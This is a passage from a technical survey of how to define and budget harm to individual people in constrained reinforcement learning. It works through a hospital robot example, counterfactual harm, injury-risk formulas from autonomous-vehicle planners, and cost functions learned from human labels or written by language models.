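Even a perfect trial could not show which of the two treatments does more harm. It would find that half of untreated patients recover and that 80 per cent recover on either treatment. For each treatment, these figures are compatible with any harm between 0, if everyone who dies on it would also have died without it, and 0.2, if all of them would have lived. Richens and colleagues get their figures of 0 and 0.1 from assumptions about how the treatments work.

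*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that even when the choice of treatment is as good as random, data can determine the expected loss only if the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one possible outcome. The harm is max(0, Y_0 − Y_1), where Y_0 is the untreated outcome and Y_1 the treated one, with recovery as 1 and death as 0. This equals Y_0(1 − Y_1), which fails this requirement because it multiplies the two outcomes.

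One response is to assume the worst case. Richens and colleagues point out that the harm cannot exceed the smaller of two measurable rates, recovery without treatment and death with it, which here gives a bound of 0.2. If the agent keeps this bound within a budget, the true harm also stays within that budget. But the bound is the same for both treatments, and a budget of 0.05 would let the agent treat only a quarter of patients, giving a recovery rate of 57.5 per cent instead of 80. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) find a related limit for an outside observer of an AI system. The observer can use the system's behaviour to narrow down the harm that its internal model predicts, but not to determine it exactly.

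Added assumptions can make it possible to estimate counterfactual harm from data. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study software that makes an expert choose from a shortlist of answers. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist. They assume that shortening a list never turns a correct choice into a wrong one if the right answer stays on it. The harm then equals the share of cases in which the expert would have been right alone but the shortlist omits the right answer, which can be estimated from experts' unaided choices. No experiment can test this assumption, because it concerns what the same expert would choose in the same case with two different lists. A weaker assumption about success rates is testable, but it gives only upper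 and lower bounds on the harm.

For the hospital robot, the matching assumption is that slowing down never injures anyone who would have been unhurt at full speed. If slow driving is the default, the harm of driving at full speed is then the difference between the injury rates at the two speeds. The assumption seems reasonable for collisions but less so for crowded corridors, where people may trip over a slow robot.

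Another option is to use a simulator. Richens and colleagues note that its random inputs are known, so a designer can replay the same corridor with the same random numbers and change only the robot's action. The result is exact for the simulated patient, but its accuracy for the real patient depends on how good the simulation is.

The designer can also drop the maximum and constrain the expected value of (utility under the default action − actual utility). This value depends only on two averages, both of which experiments can measure. The constraint then sets a floor on the person's average wellbeing. But benefits now cancel harms, and treatments 1 and 2 become indistinguishable again.

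Some critics would accept that trade-off. Beckers and colleagues read Pearl's side of the medical debate as proposing to treat a patient only if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. If treatment 2 is the only one available and λ is 4, the rule refuses treatment because the probability of benefit is 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. Recovery then falls from 80 to 50 per cent. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the general point that when the outcome is death, the policy a counterfactual approach selects will usually let more people die. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) argues that the two approaches always agree on whether harm occurs, and lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. They still disagree on whether a death that the doctor causes should count for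 more than one that the doctor fails to prevent, and a designer who sets a tight budget on counterfactual harm assumes that it should.

### Harm as a loss of prospects

Two proposals from reinforcement learning measure the effect on another person by that person's expected future reward. This measure covers delayed harm, such as harm from the fallen walking frame.

In *Be Considerate*, the acting agent finishes its task in some state s′, and others then act from there. Each of them has a value function V, which gives the total reward they can expect from a state. The acting agent receives its own reward plus a "caring coefficient" times the others' average V(s′). One variant replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s_0)), where s_0 is the initial state, so that the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains nothing for making them better off. Since

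min(V(s′), V(s_0)) = V(s_0) − max(0, V(s_0) − V(s′)),

this amounts to penalising a shortfall from the earlier state. A CMDP could put a budget on each person's shortfall instead.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, two agents each need the only key to a workshop. With a caring coefficient near zero, the acting agent left with the key, scoring −24 while the other agent scored −123. With a coefficient between 1/90 and 1, it returned the key, scoring −25 to the other agent's −33. Above 1, it let the other agent go first, and the scores were reversed. The other agent's loss can be measured from the −25 it gets by going first. A budget of 8 on that loss would also have made the acting agent return the key, without a search for the right coefficient.

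In another test, the shortest path crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever anyone walked through. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the acting agent crossed the garden, and with 1 it walked around. With 10 it also gave up 50 points to build a fence, which protected the owner but left a third agent worse off by forcing it to take the longer path too.

The method requires at least rough knowledge of what the others want and what they can do. In the tests the designers supplied this information, and *Be Considerate* does not specify how else to obtain it. The others must also follow fixed policies. In the version where they act after the agent, the agent may have an incentive never to finish, because it receives the penalty for its effect on them only at the end.

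*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a method that needs less information about the other person, because the agent uses itself as the model. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action. Empathic Deep Q-Learning first trains one on the agent's own rewards. At each step it also constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and the other individual have swapped places, and the network estimates that state's value to the agent. A second network learns a weighted average of the agent's own value and this swapped value, and the agent acts on the average. The weight on its own value is called selfishness.

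In the first test, a robot shared a room with a randomly moving cat, and either could injure the other in a collision. Selfish robots injured the cat more often and so survived longer, because the cat was the only danger. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without injuring it. In the second test, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less than the one before. The rewards were most equal when selfishness was 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

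The cat was safe because the robot could be hurt in the same way. Bussmann and colleagues assume that the robot and the other individual receive similar rewards in similar situations. They note that this is not true of all rewards, since a robot may gain from plugging itself into a wall socket and a cat would not. The assumption is a bad one for the hospital, where a bump that barely scratches the robot can break a patient's hip, so the swapped value would be most wrong for the frailest people. The method also requires a way to locate the other individual and construct the swapped state. In the tests this worked even when the robot could not see the cat, but the method considered only one other individual at a time.

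### Units and fair budgets

Suppose the designer multiplies both person i's cost function and the budget d_i by a positive number k. The expected total becomes kJ_i(π), and the constraint becomes kJ_i(π) ≤ kd_i. Dividing by k gives J_i(π) ≤ d_i, so the same policies satisfy both constraints.

For the patient in the corridor, taking k = 100 changes the costs from 0.8 and 0.1 to 80 and 10, and the budget from 0.5 to 50. The robot still takes the short route on 4/7 of trips, because the patient's Lagrange multiplier falls from 4.29 to 0.0429, which offsets the larger costs. The nurse's cost can stay in its old unit or measure something else. The constraints therefore need no common scale between people, but each person's cost and budget must use the same unit, so changing only the cost is a measurement error. Rescaling can still disrupt learning, because with the same step size each update would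 move the effective penalty k² times as far, or 10,000 times in this example.

Methods that add people's rewards together lack this property. In the garden test, multiplying all the owner's rewards by ten would have the same effect as raising the caring coefficient from 1 to 10, which changes the agent's choice from a detour to a fence. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may be on very different scales and that suitable coefficients may be hard to find.

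Choosing the budgets again raises the question of how to compare harm between people. The patient's budget is 0.5 and the nurse's is 2, but whether this protects the patient more depends on what one unit of cost means for each of them. The solver does not need this information, but when budgets conflict, as they did between the patient in the corridor and the patient waiting for medicine, someone has to make the comparison to decide whose limit to relax.

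A designer might try to avoid the comparison by requiring the same percentage cut in everyone's cost, which needs no common unit, but this rule ignores how serious each person's harm is. Suppose it halves everyone's cost relative to a robot that always takes the short route. The nurse's cost would have to fall from 1 to 0.5, which only the long route achieves, so the robot would take the long route every time. The reward would drop to 7, even if the nurse's only harm is having to step aside.

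A shared scale is easier to defend for physical injury. The probability of a broken bone means much the same for a nurse as for a visitor, and crash-injury formulas can estimate it from speed. Comparing the nurse's irritation with the patient's fear is harder. Beckers and colleagues observe that adding up harms assumes that a harm of 1 to one person matters as much as a harm of 1 to another. Their remedy for unfairness still requires a common unit, because it adds a penalty when the average harm to some identifiable group, which may be a single person, exceeds the general average by a set amount.

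### Severity and frequency

A single cost function also has to set how much different harms to the same person count relative to each other. Suppose startling the patient has a cost of 0.01 and breaking their hip has a cost of 100. A budget of 0.5 per delivery then allows 50 startles, or a 1 in 200 chance of a broken hip. In a hospital that makes 200 deliveries a day, a robot could break a hip every day on average and stay within the budget.

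Raising the cost of a broken hip to 100,000 would reduce the permitted risk to 1 in 200,000. But a robot that used its whole budget on startles would have none left for even that risk, so it would have to trade startles against the risk of a broken hip. It is simpler to give the patient two cost functions, one for nuisance and one for injury, each with its own budget. The robot then cannot offset a greater risk of injury by avoiding startles, and the designer can state the injury budget directly as a probability.

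*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly separates how many people in a population are harmed from how much they lose. Its harm rate is the proportion of people who do worse under one action than they would have under another, and its harm value is the expected size of their loss. If one action causes a loss of 0.01 for each of 100 people and another causes a loss of 1 for one person, the total losses are equal, but the first has 100 times the harm rate. Limiting only the rate would favour the action that concentrates the loss on one person.

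Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who compares one premature death with five million moderate headaches. If harms add up across people, enough headaches would be worse than the death. With per-person budgets, each headache counts only against the sufferer's own budget, and the death still exceeds the victim's budget.

But the same budgets can permit many deaths. In Norcross's third case, five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying. That risk might be within a reasonable limit for each person, yet about five of them will die. An agent that affects large numbers of people therefore also needs a limit on the expected number of deaths. This again requires summing across people, though only for a harm that is comparable between them.

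Beckers and colleagues attribute people's reactions to such cases to ignoring the small, familiar risk of driving to the pharmacy and exaggerating the small, unfamiliar risk of a poisonous gas. They suggest weighting the probabilities accordingly when calculating harm. A standard CMDP cannot do this directly, because its costs are ordinary expectations. The weights are also a doubtful guide to protecting others, because a driver's choice to ignore a one-in-a-million risk to themselves gives them no reason to ignore the same risk to a pedestrian.

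## Writing the cost by hand

The hospital robot can use a definition of harm only once the designer has turned it into a formula that the robot or a simulator can compute. The most direct way is to write the formula by hand. The designer picks something measurable that tends to go with harm, such as contact, distance or speed, and decides how the cost depends on it.

### Contact, personal space and time to collision

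The simplest cost is an indicator of contact:

c_i = 1 if the robot touches person i, and 0 otherwise.

If each contact counts once, the expected total cost is the expected number of contacts. A budget of 0.001 per delivery then allows an average of one contact per 1,000 deliveries, which is easy to explain to ward staff.

A proximity cost starts before contact. If ρ is the radius of a person's personal space, one version is

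c_i = max(0, 1 − distance/ρ),

which is zero outside the radius and rises to 1 at contact. Kent and Chernova's intrusion cost for the astronaut is of the same type.

The third form uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the time left before the robot and the person collide if both keep their present speed and direction. It equals the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, and it is infinite if they are not on course to collide. With a warning time τ, the cost is

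c_i = max(0, 1 − TTC/τ).

The table applies all three to the robot and a patient, with a personal space of 1.2 metres and a warning time of 4 seconds.

| Situation | Contact | Proximity | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot passes 0.3 m from the patient at 2 m/s, on a parallel path | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Robot is 2 m away, driving straight at the patient at 1 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Robot touches the patient at 0.1 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
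| Robot hits the patient at 2 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three formulas assign the same cost to a gentle touch and a hard hit, so none of them encourages the robot to soften an impact that it can't avoid.

The contact indicator also stays at zero until contact occurs, even when the robot can no longer avoid it. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs a metre to stop from 2 m/s, so half a metre from the patient it can't stop in time, yet its cost is still zero. The CMDP still accounts for this, because the expected total cost includes the contact that follows. But if the agent learns from recorded data in which a supervisor pressed the stop button whenever the robot got too close, the data contain no contacts and every state looks equally safe. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call states with no current cost but unavoidable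 later contact safe but infeasible, and they found that existing methods trained on such data often produced unsafe policies.

Rare costs are hard to learn from even when the data include them. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained an agent to drive a simulated car. Its risk cost stayed near zero apart from occasional spikes, and the agent exceeded its cost limit unless they made it revisit those spikes more often during training.

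A proximity cost ignores speed, so it can favour fast passes. A robot that passes a standing patient at 2 m/s spends half as long inside the 1.2-metre radius as one that passes at 1 m/s, so it accumulates half the cost, although it would do more damage in a collision. Multiplying the cost by the robot's speed makes the two totals equal. To favour the slow pass, the cost has to rise more than proportionally with speed. The proximity cost also penalises the robot when a nurse leans over to take the medicine from it.

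Time to collision (TTC) misses people beside the robot's path. In one of Li and Okhrin's scenarios, a car follows a cyclist at a TTC of 3.2 seconds. An agent trained without a risk cost steers slightly to one side, which makes the TTC infinite, and then tries to overtake with very little room. TTC also does not reflect severity, since a 1-metre gap closing at 0.5 m/s and a 20-metre gap closing at 10 m/s both give 2 seconds.

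### A formula for injury

Car crashes injure enough people that a designer can estimate the severity of a collision from records. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. At each time step, their planner generates many possible paths for the car, calculates every road user's risk on each one, and follows the path with the lowest overall cost.

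A neural network first predicts the most likely path of each other road user, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of positions around it. The planner uses this distribution and the shapes of both road users to calculate the probability p of a collision at each moment. This probability accounts only for uncertainty about future movement, so a pedestrian whom the detectors miss has no risk value.

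Li and Okhrin use a quicker method that distorts the result. If the outlines of the car and the other road user overlap on their most likely paths, the collision probability is e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the car and the other road user's expected position, measured in standard deviations. Otherwise, it is zero. The method therefore gives a probability of zero for a child who has a one-in-ten chance of running into the road, because the child's most likely path stays on the kerb. And when the car heads for exactly the expected position, the formula gives 1 however uncertain the prediction is.

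Next comes severity, which depends largely on how suddenly a person's velocity changes. When road users A and B collide, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions of travel, Geisslinger and colleagues take the change in A's velocity as

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

The square root is the speed of one relative to the other, and the fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of the change. A logistic curve then converts Δv into a harm between 0 and 1:

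H = 1/(1 + e^(c_0 − c_1 Δv − c_area)),

where c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They fitted the coefficients to the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government sample of police-reported crashes. H stands for the probability of an injury of at least level 3, or "serious", on the six-level Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale. The implied baseline is the same journey without a collision.

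Suppose a 1,500 kg car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a 75 kg pedestrian crossing the road at 1.5 m/s. They would meet at right angles, so cos α is zero and their relative speed is 10.1 m/s. The collision would change the pedestrian's velocity by 9.6 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. The table compares keeping speed with braking. The collision probabilities and the pedestrian coefficients (c_0 = 4, c_1 = 0.3, c_area = 0) are invented for illustration.

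| | Speed at the crossing point | Pedestrian's Δv | Harm H | Peak probability p | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 m/s | 9.6 m/s | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Brake | 5 m/s | 5.0 m/s | 0.075 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

Braking cuts the risk to about an eighth, partly because a collision becomes less likely and partly because it would do less harm.

The risk in the last column is the highest value of p × H along the path. Geisslinger and colleagues use the maximum because collision probabilities at successive moments are not independent, so adding them could count the same collision several times. But the maximum can understate the risk. If the car has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian at one moment and a separate 10 per cent chance a second later, the chance of a collision is close to 20 per cent, but the maximum is still 10 per cent.

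The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. It may choose a path that exceeds R_max only if no valid path is available, and it then chooses by risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress. With R_max at 0.01, the car in the example would have to brake. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of R_max to society and suggest the current safety level of human drivers as a first indication.

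R_max resembles a budget, but it applies afresh to each path, so repeated risks to the same person never add up against a limit.

The coefficients need as much checking as the formula. Li and Okhrin list one set for their version, c_0 = 4.457 and c_1 = 0.177, with no separate values for pedestrians. With speeds in metres per second, these give the pedestrian in the example a 6 per cent chance of serious injury, not the 25 per cent used for illustration. They also give a chance of just over 1 per cent when Δv is zero. A logistic curve never reaches zero, and police records probably contain few harmless collisions that would lower it at low speeds. A designer should therefore not copy such a formula into a hospital robot that moves at walking pace.

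### Weighing one person's risk against another's

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) uses a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right to illustrate the next problem. Moving right puts more risk on the cyclist, and moving left puts more on the people in the car.

The planner settles such cases by combining everyone's risks into one number:

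J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

J_B is the average risk across road users, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. J_M depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger. The planner adds costs for discomfort and slow progress and picks the path with the lowest total. It is not a CMDP agent because it has no learned policy, no expected total over a long run, and no separate budget for each person.

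The weighted sum can also reward the planner for making someone less safe. Suppose two road users have risks of 0.01 and 0.03. Their average is 0.02 and the difference is 0.02, so with both weights at 1 these terms add up to 0.04. If the safer person's risk rises to 0.03, the average becomes 0.03 and the difference becomes 0, so the total falls to 0.03 although neither person is safer. Per-person budgets never create this incentive, because raising one person's cost can't help satisfy anyone else's constraint.

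Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, their planner left the car about as safe as the selfish one did and gave other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, much lower risks. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car.

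This is good evidence that the planner follows its formula, but weaker evidence that it would prevent injuries, because it was scored with the same risk model it used to steer the car. In the collisions that happened in the simulations, the ethical and selfish planners did similar total harm to other road users, though there were few collisions. The simulated traffic also never reacted to the car, so the test left out the discount for responsibility.

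Li and Okhrin used the injury formula in a constrained agent, but with one pooled cost for everybody. They trained it on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested it on 75 others. An agent with no risk cost imposed an average risk of 0.398 on other road users. With the tightest cost limit, an agent that counted everyone's risk reduced this to 0.071, and one that counted only its own risk reduced it to 0.099. The latter result suggests that much of the benefit came simply from driving more carefully.

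A designer who wants separate budgets can keep the injury formula and drop the weighted sum. The cost to person i at each step would be the probability of a collision during that step times the harm it would do, so the expected total is the expected number of serious injuries to that person. Adding up the planner's risk values would overcount the risk, because each value covers a whole planned path. At ten plans a second, a two-second approach to one pedestrian would count about 20 times.

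### Value judgements in the formula

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age, sex and quality of life, in line with the requirements of ethics committees. In a planner that trades one person's risk against another's, including age could steer the car away from a frail pedestrian and towards a sturdy one. This objection to including age is weaker when each person has a separate budget. Raising only the harm estimate for the patient with the walking frame gives that patient more protection without loosening anyone's limit. If frailty were left out, the cost function would treat a fall as equally serious for the patient and the nurse.

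The formula does separate protected road users, who are inside vehicles, from unprotected ones such as pedestrians and cyclists, with a regression for each. This, too, follows an ethics committee's recommendation, but it also improves accuracy, because the same change in velocity does more damage to someone without a vehicle around them. Geisslinger and colleagues also made the impact areas symmetrical so that the crash data would not bias the planner against front-seat passengers. They declined to rank death against a lifelong injury and ignored property damage.

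The most contentious choice is the discount for responsibility. Each road user gets a number r_i from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and the discount is

J_R = Σ_i r_i R_i,

where R_i is that person's risk. Someone who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher r_i, as does a driver who had room to avoid the danger. Every motor vehicle gets a small one for the danger that its mass brings to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fair, and that it discourages people from stepping out in front of cars that they know will stop.

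The discount is never supposed to make the planner favor injuring a responsible person. But the printed formula divides J_B, the average risk, by the number of road users and does not divide J_R. With four road users, increasing the danger to anyone with an r_i above 0.25 would therefore lower the sum of these two terms. Dividing J_R by the number of road users fixes this.

Even a correct discount depends on who is to blame, which a car can rarely determine. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that someone who runs into the road carelessly differs from someone running for their life, and that the software may be unable to distinguish them. In Tempe, Elaine Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, so such a rule could have reduced the weight given to her risk. In a CMDP, multiplying her cost by 0.5 would have the same effect as doubling her budget.

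### Risk from the other person's side

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that planners of this kind estimate risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and cuts in. The automated car may calculate a low risk because it has its own plan to work from, but the other driver has not seen it coming and faces a much less predictable situation. A collision can also harm one side more than the other.

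They say that Geisslinger's planner accounts for neither difference. They are right about uncertainty but seem wrong about severity, because the velocity formula gives each party its own Δv (9.6 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car).

Their own planner calculates two risks for each encounter, one from the car's side and one from the other road user's. To calculate the second, it estimates how uncertain the other person is about what the car will do. They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 at T-junctions and the rest in merging or motorway traffic. An egoistic version minimised the car's own risk, an altruistic version the others' risk, and a collective version the average of the two.

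Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put too much risk on the car. The collective version also adapted to how well others could predict its path. In one merging scenario, it took a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly sure where it would go and waited for a wider one when they were not.

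The test does not show how much the change of perspective contributes. The egoistic version ignores everyone else's risk, so a planner could improve on it just by counting that risk. Geisslinger's planner already does this, but the study did not include it in the comparison. Good models of what other road users expect do not exist yet, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, the same for everyone in a scenario. As in Geisslinger's test, the surrounding traffic never reacted.

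Another person's uncertainty matters to a per-person cost because it can frighten them or make them do something dangerous, such as swerving. A patient facing away from the hospital robot may step backwards into its path, and a good collision probability should include that chance. Fright belongs under the patient's separate nuisance cost, and a chime before the robot passes may be enough to reduce it.

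### Costs written in words

A ward sister can say "keep away from patients who are walking" much more easily than she can write it as a formula. *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns sentences into costs for teams of simulated robots.

One language model first shortens the written rule. A second model converts both the rule and a text description of each robot's surroundings into lists of numbers, and the system measures how similar they are. It then asks a language model, such as Llama3-8B, whether the robot has broken the rule. The predicted cost is

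ĉ_i = v_i × similarity,

where v_i is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Here i stands for a robot that might break the rule, not a person it might harm, and the costs of all the robots go into a single total.

Wang and colleagues checked the results against the simulator's own count of contacts with hazards. Their robots were usually about as safe as robots trained on the true cost, or slightly less safe. In one test, removing the yes-or-no question cut the average reward from 11.6 to 5.1 and reduced violations only from 5.8 to 4.8. The drop in violations was well within the noise. Similarity alone probably made the robots too timid, because a description that mentions a hazard resembles a rule about that hazard even when the robot is at a safe distance. For the same reason, the size of ĉ_i measures how alike two texts are, not how badly anyone is hurt.

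Xue and colleagues use a language model to write the cost function once, before training. They give it a description of the task, the safety rule in words, and an instruction to be stricter than the rule requires. The model returns a function that labels each state 0 or 1. Two checks follow:

1. The function must flag every one of 100 known unsafe samples.
2. The share of the safe data that it flags must fall within a set range, so that it is strict but not useless.

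If the function fails, the system returns a description of the failure to the language model and requests another function. Once it has a working function, the system uses a learned model of the environment to simulate possible outcomes from each recorded state. The simulations identify states from which a violation can no longer be avoided, which a plain contact indicator misses in recorded data.

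Xue and colleagues tested the method on 17 simulated navigation and speed-control tasks, using data from which they had removed every violation. FISOR, the existing algorithm that worked best with the method, was safe on none of the tasks alone and on 15 with the generated costs, but its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Results counted as safe if the average cost per run was at most 10, although the stated aim was zero. Results were less safe when they skipped the checks, dropped the instruction to be strict, or used DeepSeek R1 as the language model instead of o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

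Passing the first check gives only limited assurance. If the 100 samples were a random selection of unsafe states, a function that caught them all could still miss up to about 3 per cent of unsafe states, at 95 per cent confidence. The check also cannot show whether the function covers a type of harm that is absent from the samples. Neither study measured harm to people, and both used simulators that could count violations exactly. A hospital would have to collect its own examples of unsafe behaviour towards each kind of person before it could run the same checks.

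A cost function that a language model writes in advance is also easier to examine than a model that judges each step. A safety engineer can read, correct and freeze the written function. When the model judges each step, the engineer can only sample its answers and look for mistakes, because it gives a new answer each time.

### What people can check, and what they forget

Anyone can read a written cost and challenge it. For instance, a reader can see from the planner's formula, before any car drives, that it rewards making the safer person less safe. The planner's software is also public, in TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* repository. Within a year of the article's journal publication, the same journal published Kirchmair and Paulo's (2023) *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which discusses the planner's ethics. A hospital could likewise publish its robot's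 injury formula and budgets so that patients' groups could challenge them. For his thesis, Geisslinger surveyed people about their preferences in traffic situations and used the answers to set the planner's weights.

This openness is a strong reason to write the cost for serious physical injury by hand, since the causes are well understood and crash records exist. The case is weaker for harms that nobody can measure directly, because the designer has to use a proxy. An agent that maximises reward will exploit any gap between the proxy and the harm, as the robot does when it hurries past a patient to reduce its proximity cost. A proxy can also be less accurate for some groups of people than for others.

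Nashed and colleagues observe that it is extremely difficult to write rules for ethical behaviour that are expressive, effective and general. Even a correct cost is not enough if the designers forget an action the agent needs. In the paper's example, a power company's planning agent can set only a high or a low price, so it sometimes overcharges customers whom a normal price would have served.

In the hospital, a patient might step aside for the robot, trip over the walking frame and fall. The contact, time-to-collision and injury formulas can all give this a cost of zero, because the robot never touched the patient and may never have been on course to. The designer can add a term for people who have to step aside, but only after someone has thought of it or seen it happen. A nurse who saw the fall would know at once, without a formula, that the robot had caused harm.

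## Learning a cost from labels and comparisons

A designer can collect many judgements like the nurse's and fit a function to them instead of writing a formula. The result is a cost model, usually a neural network, written ĉ to distinguish it from the true cost c. A rater is anyone who supplies the judgements, and need not be the person at risk. In the simplest case, one rater judges the harm to one person, such as the patient with the walking frame.

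### What to ask the rater

| Feedback | What the rater does | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a moment | Calls each step safe or unsafe | When the harm happened |
| Label on a run | Watches a whole run and answers once | Whether there was harm, but not when |
| Comparison | Watches two runs and picks the safer one | Their order, but not whether either is acceptable |
| Correction | Watches live and steers the robot | Which direction is safer at that moment |

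Labelling a whole 1,000-step run (or trajectory) takes one answer instead of the 1,000 needed to label every step. A harm score from 1 to 10 would give the learner more information than a yes-or-no label, but Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, prefer yes-or-no labels because earlier research found that people use numbers less consistently. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, point out that people asked to compare two runs find it hard to choose when both are equally poor, which happens often early in a robot's training.

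Xie and colleagues use corrections instead. Their robot keeps replanning a short stretch of movement, and a person who dislikes what it is doing pushes or steers it another way. The method uses only the direction of each correction, not its strength. It represents the safety constraint as a weighted sum of features chosen by the designer, and each correction narrows the range of possible weights. People needed a few tens of corrections to teach a robot arm to pour water safely. The number of corrections has a known maximum, and the method reports a failure if no combination of the features fits what people want. That warning is valuable because an ordinary cost model returns its best fit even when the fit is bad.

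Corrections require someone to be present and react before the harm occurs. They also produce a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable movements, but no measure of harm that can be added up and compared with a budget. People can provide labels and comparisons later, from recordings.

### Finding the harmful moment

Suppose a delivery lasts 500 steps and the rater labels it unsafe. The solver needs a cost for each step, but the rater did not mark which step was harmful. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

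Chirra and colleagues ask the rater to call a run unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The natural model then estimates the probability that each step is safe and multiplies these to get the probability that the whole run is safe. On long runs this product becomes so small that training is unstable. If each of 500 steps has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, for example, the product is less than one in 100 billion.

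Their solution is to copy the run's label onto every step and train a classifier on the separate steps. Many of these labels are wrong, because an unsafe run consists mostly of harmless steps. With enough data, the best estimate of the probability that a step is safe is

p = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe),

where n_safe and n_unsafe count how often that step occurs in safe and unsafe runs. The learned cost is 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise.

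The table applies this to 100 deliveries, in 20 of which the robot bumps the patient's walking frame.

| Moment | Safe runs | Unsafe runs | p | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the nurses' station | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning into the patient's bay | 10 | 20 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Bumping the frame | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The turn is harmless, but it gets a cost because a bump usually follows it. The learned cost therefore averages 0.5 per delivery, although the true average is 0.2. If the rater never overlooks an unsafe moment and the data cover every kind of step, every error is an overestimate. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within budget on the learned cost is then also within budget on the true cost.

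The drawback is excess caution, which can be hard to undo because once the robot avoids the bay, it produces no new runs there that could correct the mistake. Underestimates tend to get corrected, because the robot goes where the cost seems low and the rater objects. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one reason their agent became too cautious when it kept only recent feedback.

The learned cost also has only two values, so a light bump counts the same as a broken hip unless injuries have their own cost function and labels.

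A rater can't label every run, so the system shows them only unfamiliar ones. It converts each state into a short code that similar states share, and keeps count of the codes that have appeared in labelled runs. It sends a run to the rater if the run contains enough states with new codes. It requests fewer labels as the robot's behaviour settles down. In one test, about 1,950 runs chosen this way gave better results than 2,000 chosen at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

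Chirra and colleagues tested the method on eleven simulated control tasks and three driving scenarios. In one task, a robot had to circle an area without crossing two boundaries. With labels on about 890 whole runs, it was out of bounds on 1.9 per cent of steps and earned a reward of 36.4, compared with 46.1 for the best agent trained on the true cost. A walking robot with a speed limit needed about 4,170 labelled runs. It broke the limit on 0.05 per cent of steps and earned 2,783, compared with 2,947 for the best agent trained on the true cost.

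Labels on whole runs were not enough when the robot had to avoid small obstacles, because each contact was so brief. For these tasks, and for driving, the method used a label on every step. In one of these tasks, it requested labels on 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 8 million labels. At one label per second, a rater would need 91 days without a break. In all the tasks, a script computed the labels from the true cost. Bumping into a patient in a corridor is also brief, so the hospital robot would probably need a label on every step too.

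A learned cost can be used for more than one robot. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple robot, leaving the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the model's inputs, and then used it unchanged to train a four-legged robot. On the circling task, the four-legged robot earned less reward with the transferred cost than with the true one (2.00 compared with 2.69), but it was out of bounds less often. A hospital might therefore be able to keep its labels when it replaces its robots.

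### When the limit is unknown too

Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer knows the budget. But a rater who says a delivery was "too rough" is judging both how much harm there was and how much is tolerable. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, learn from such judgements without knowing either the cost or the limit. They assume that undesirable behaviour adds up during a run, that the run becomes unacceptable once the total passes a hidden limit, and that nothing the robot does afterwards can change this.

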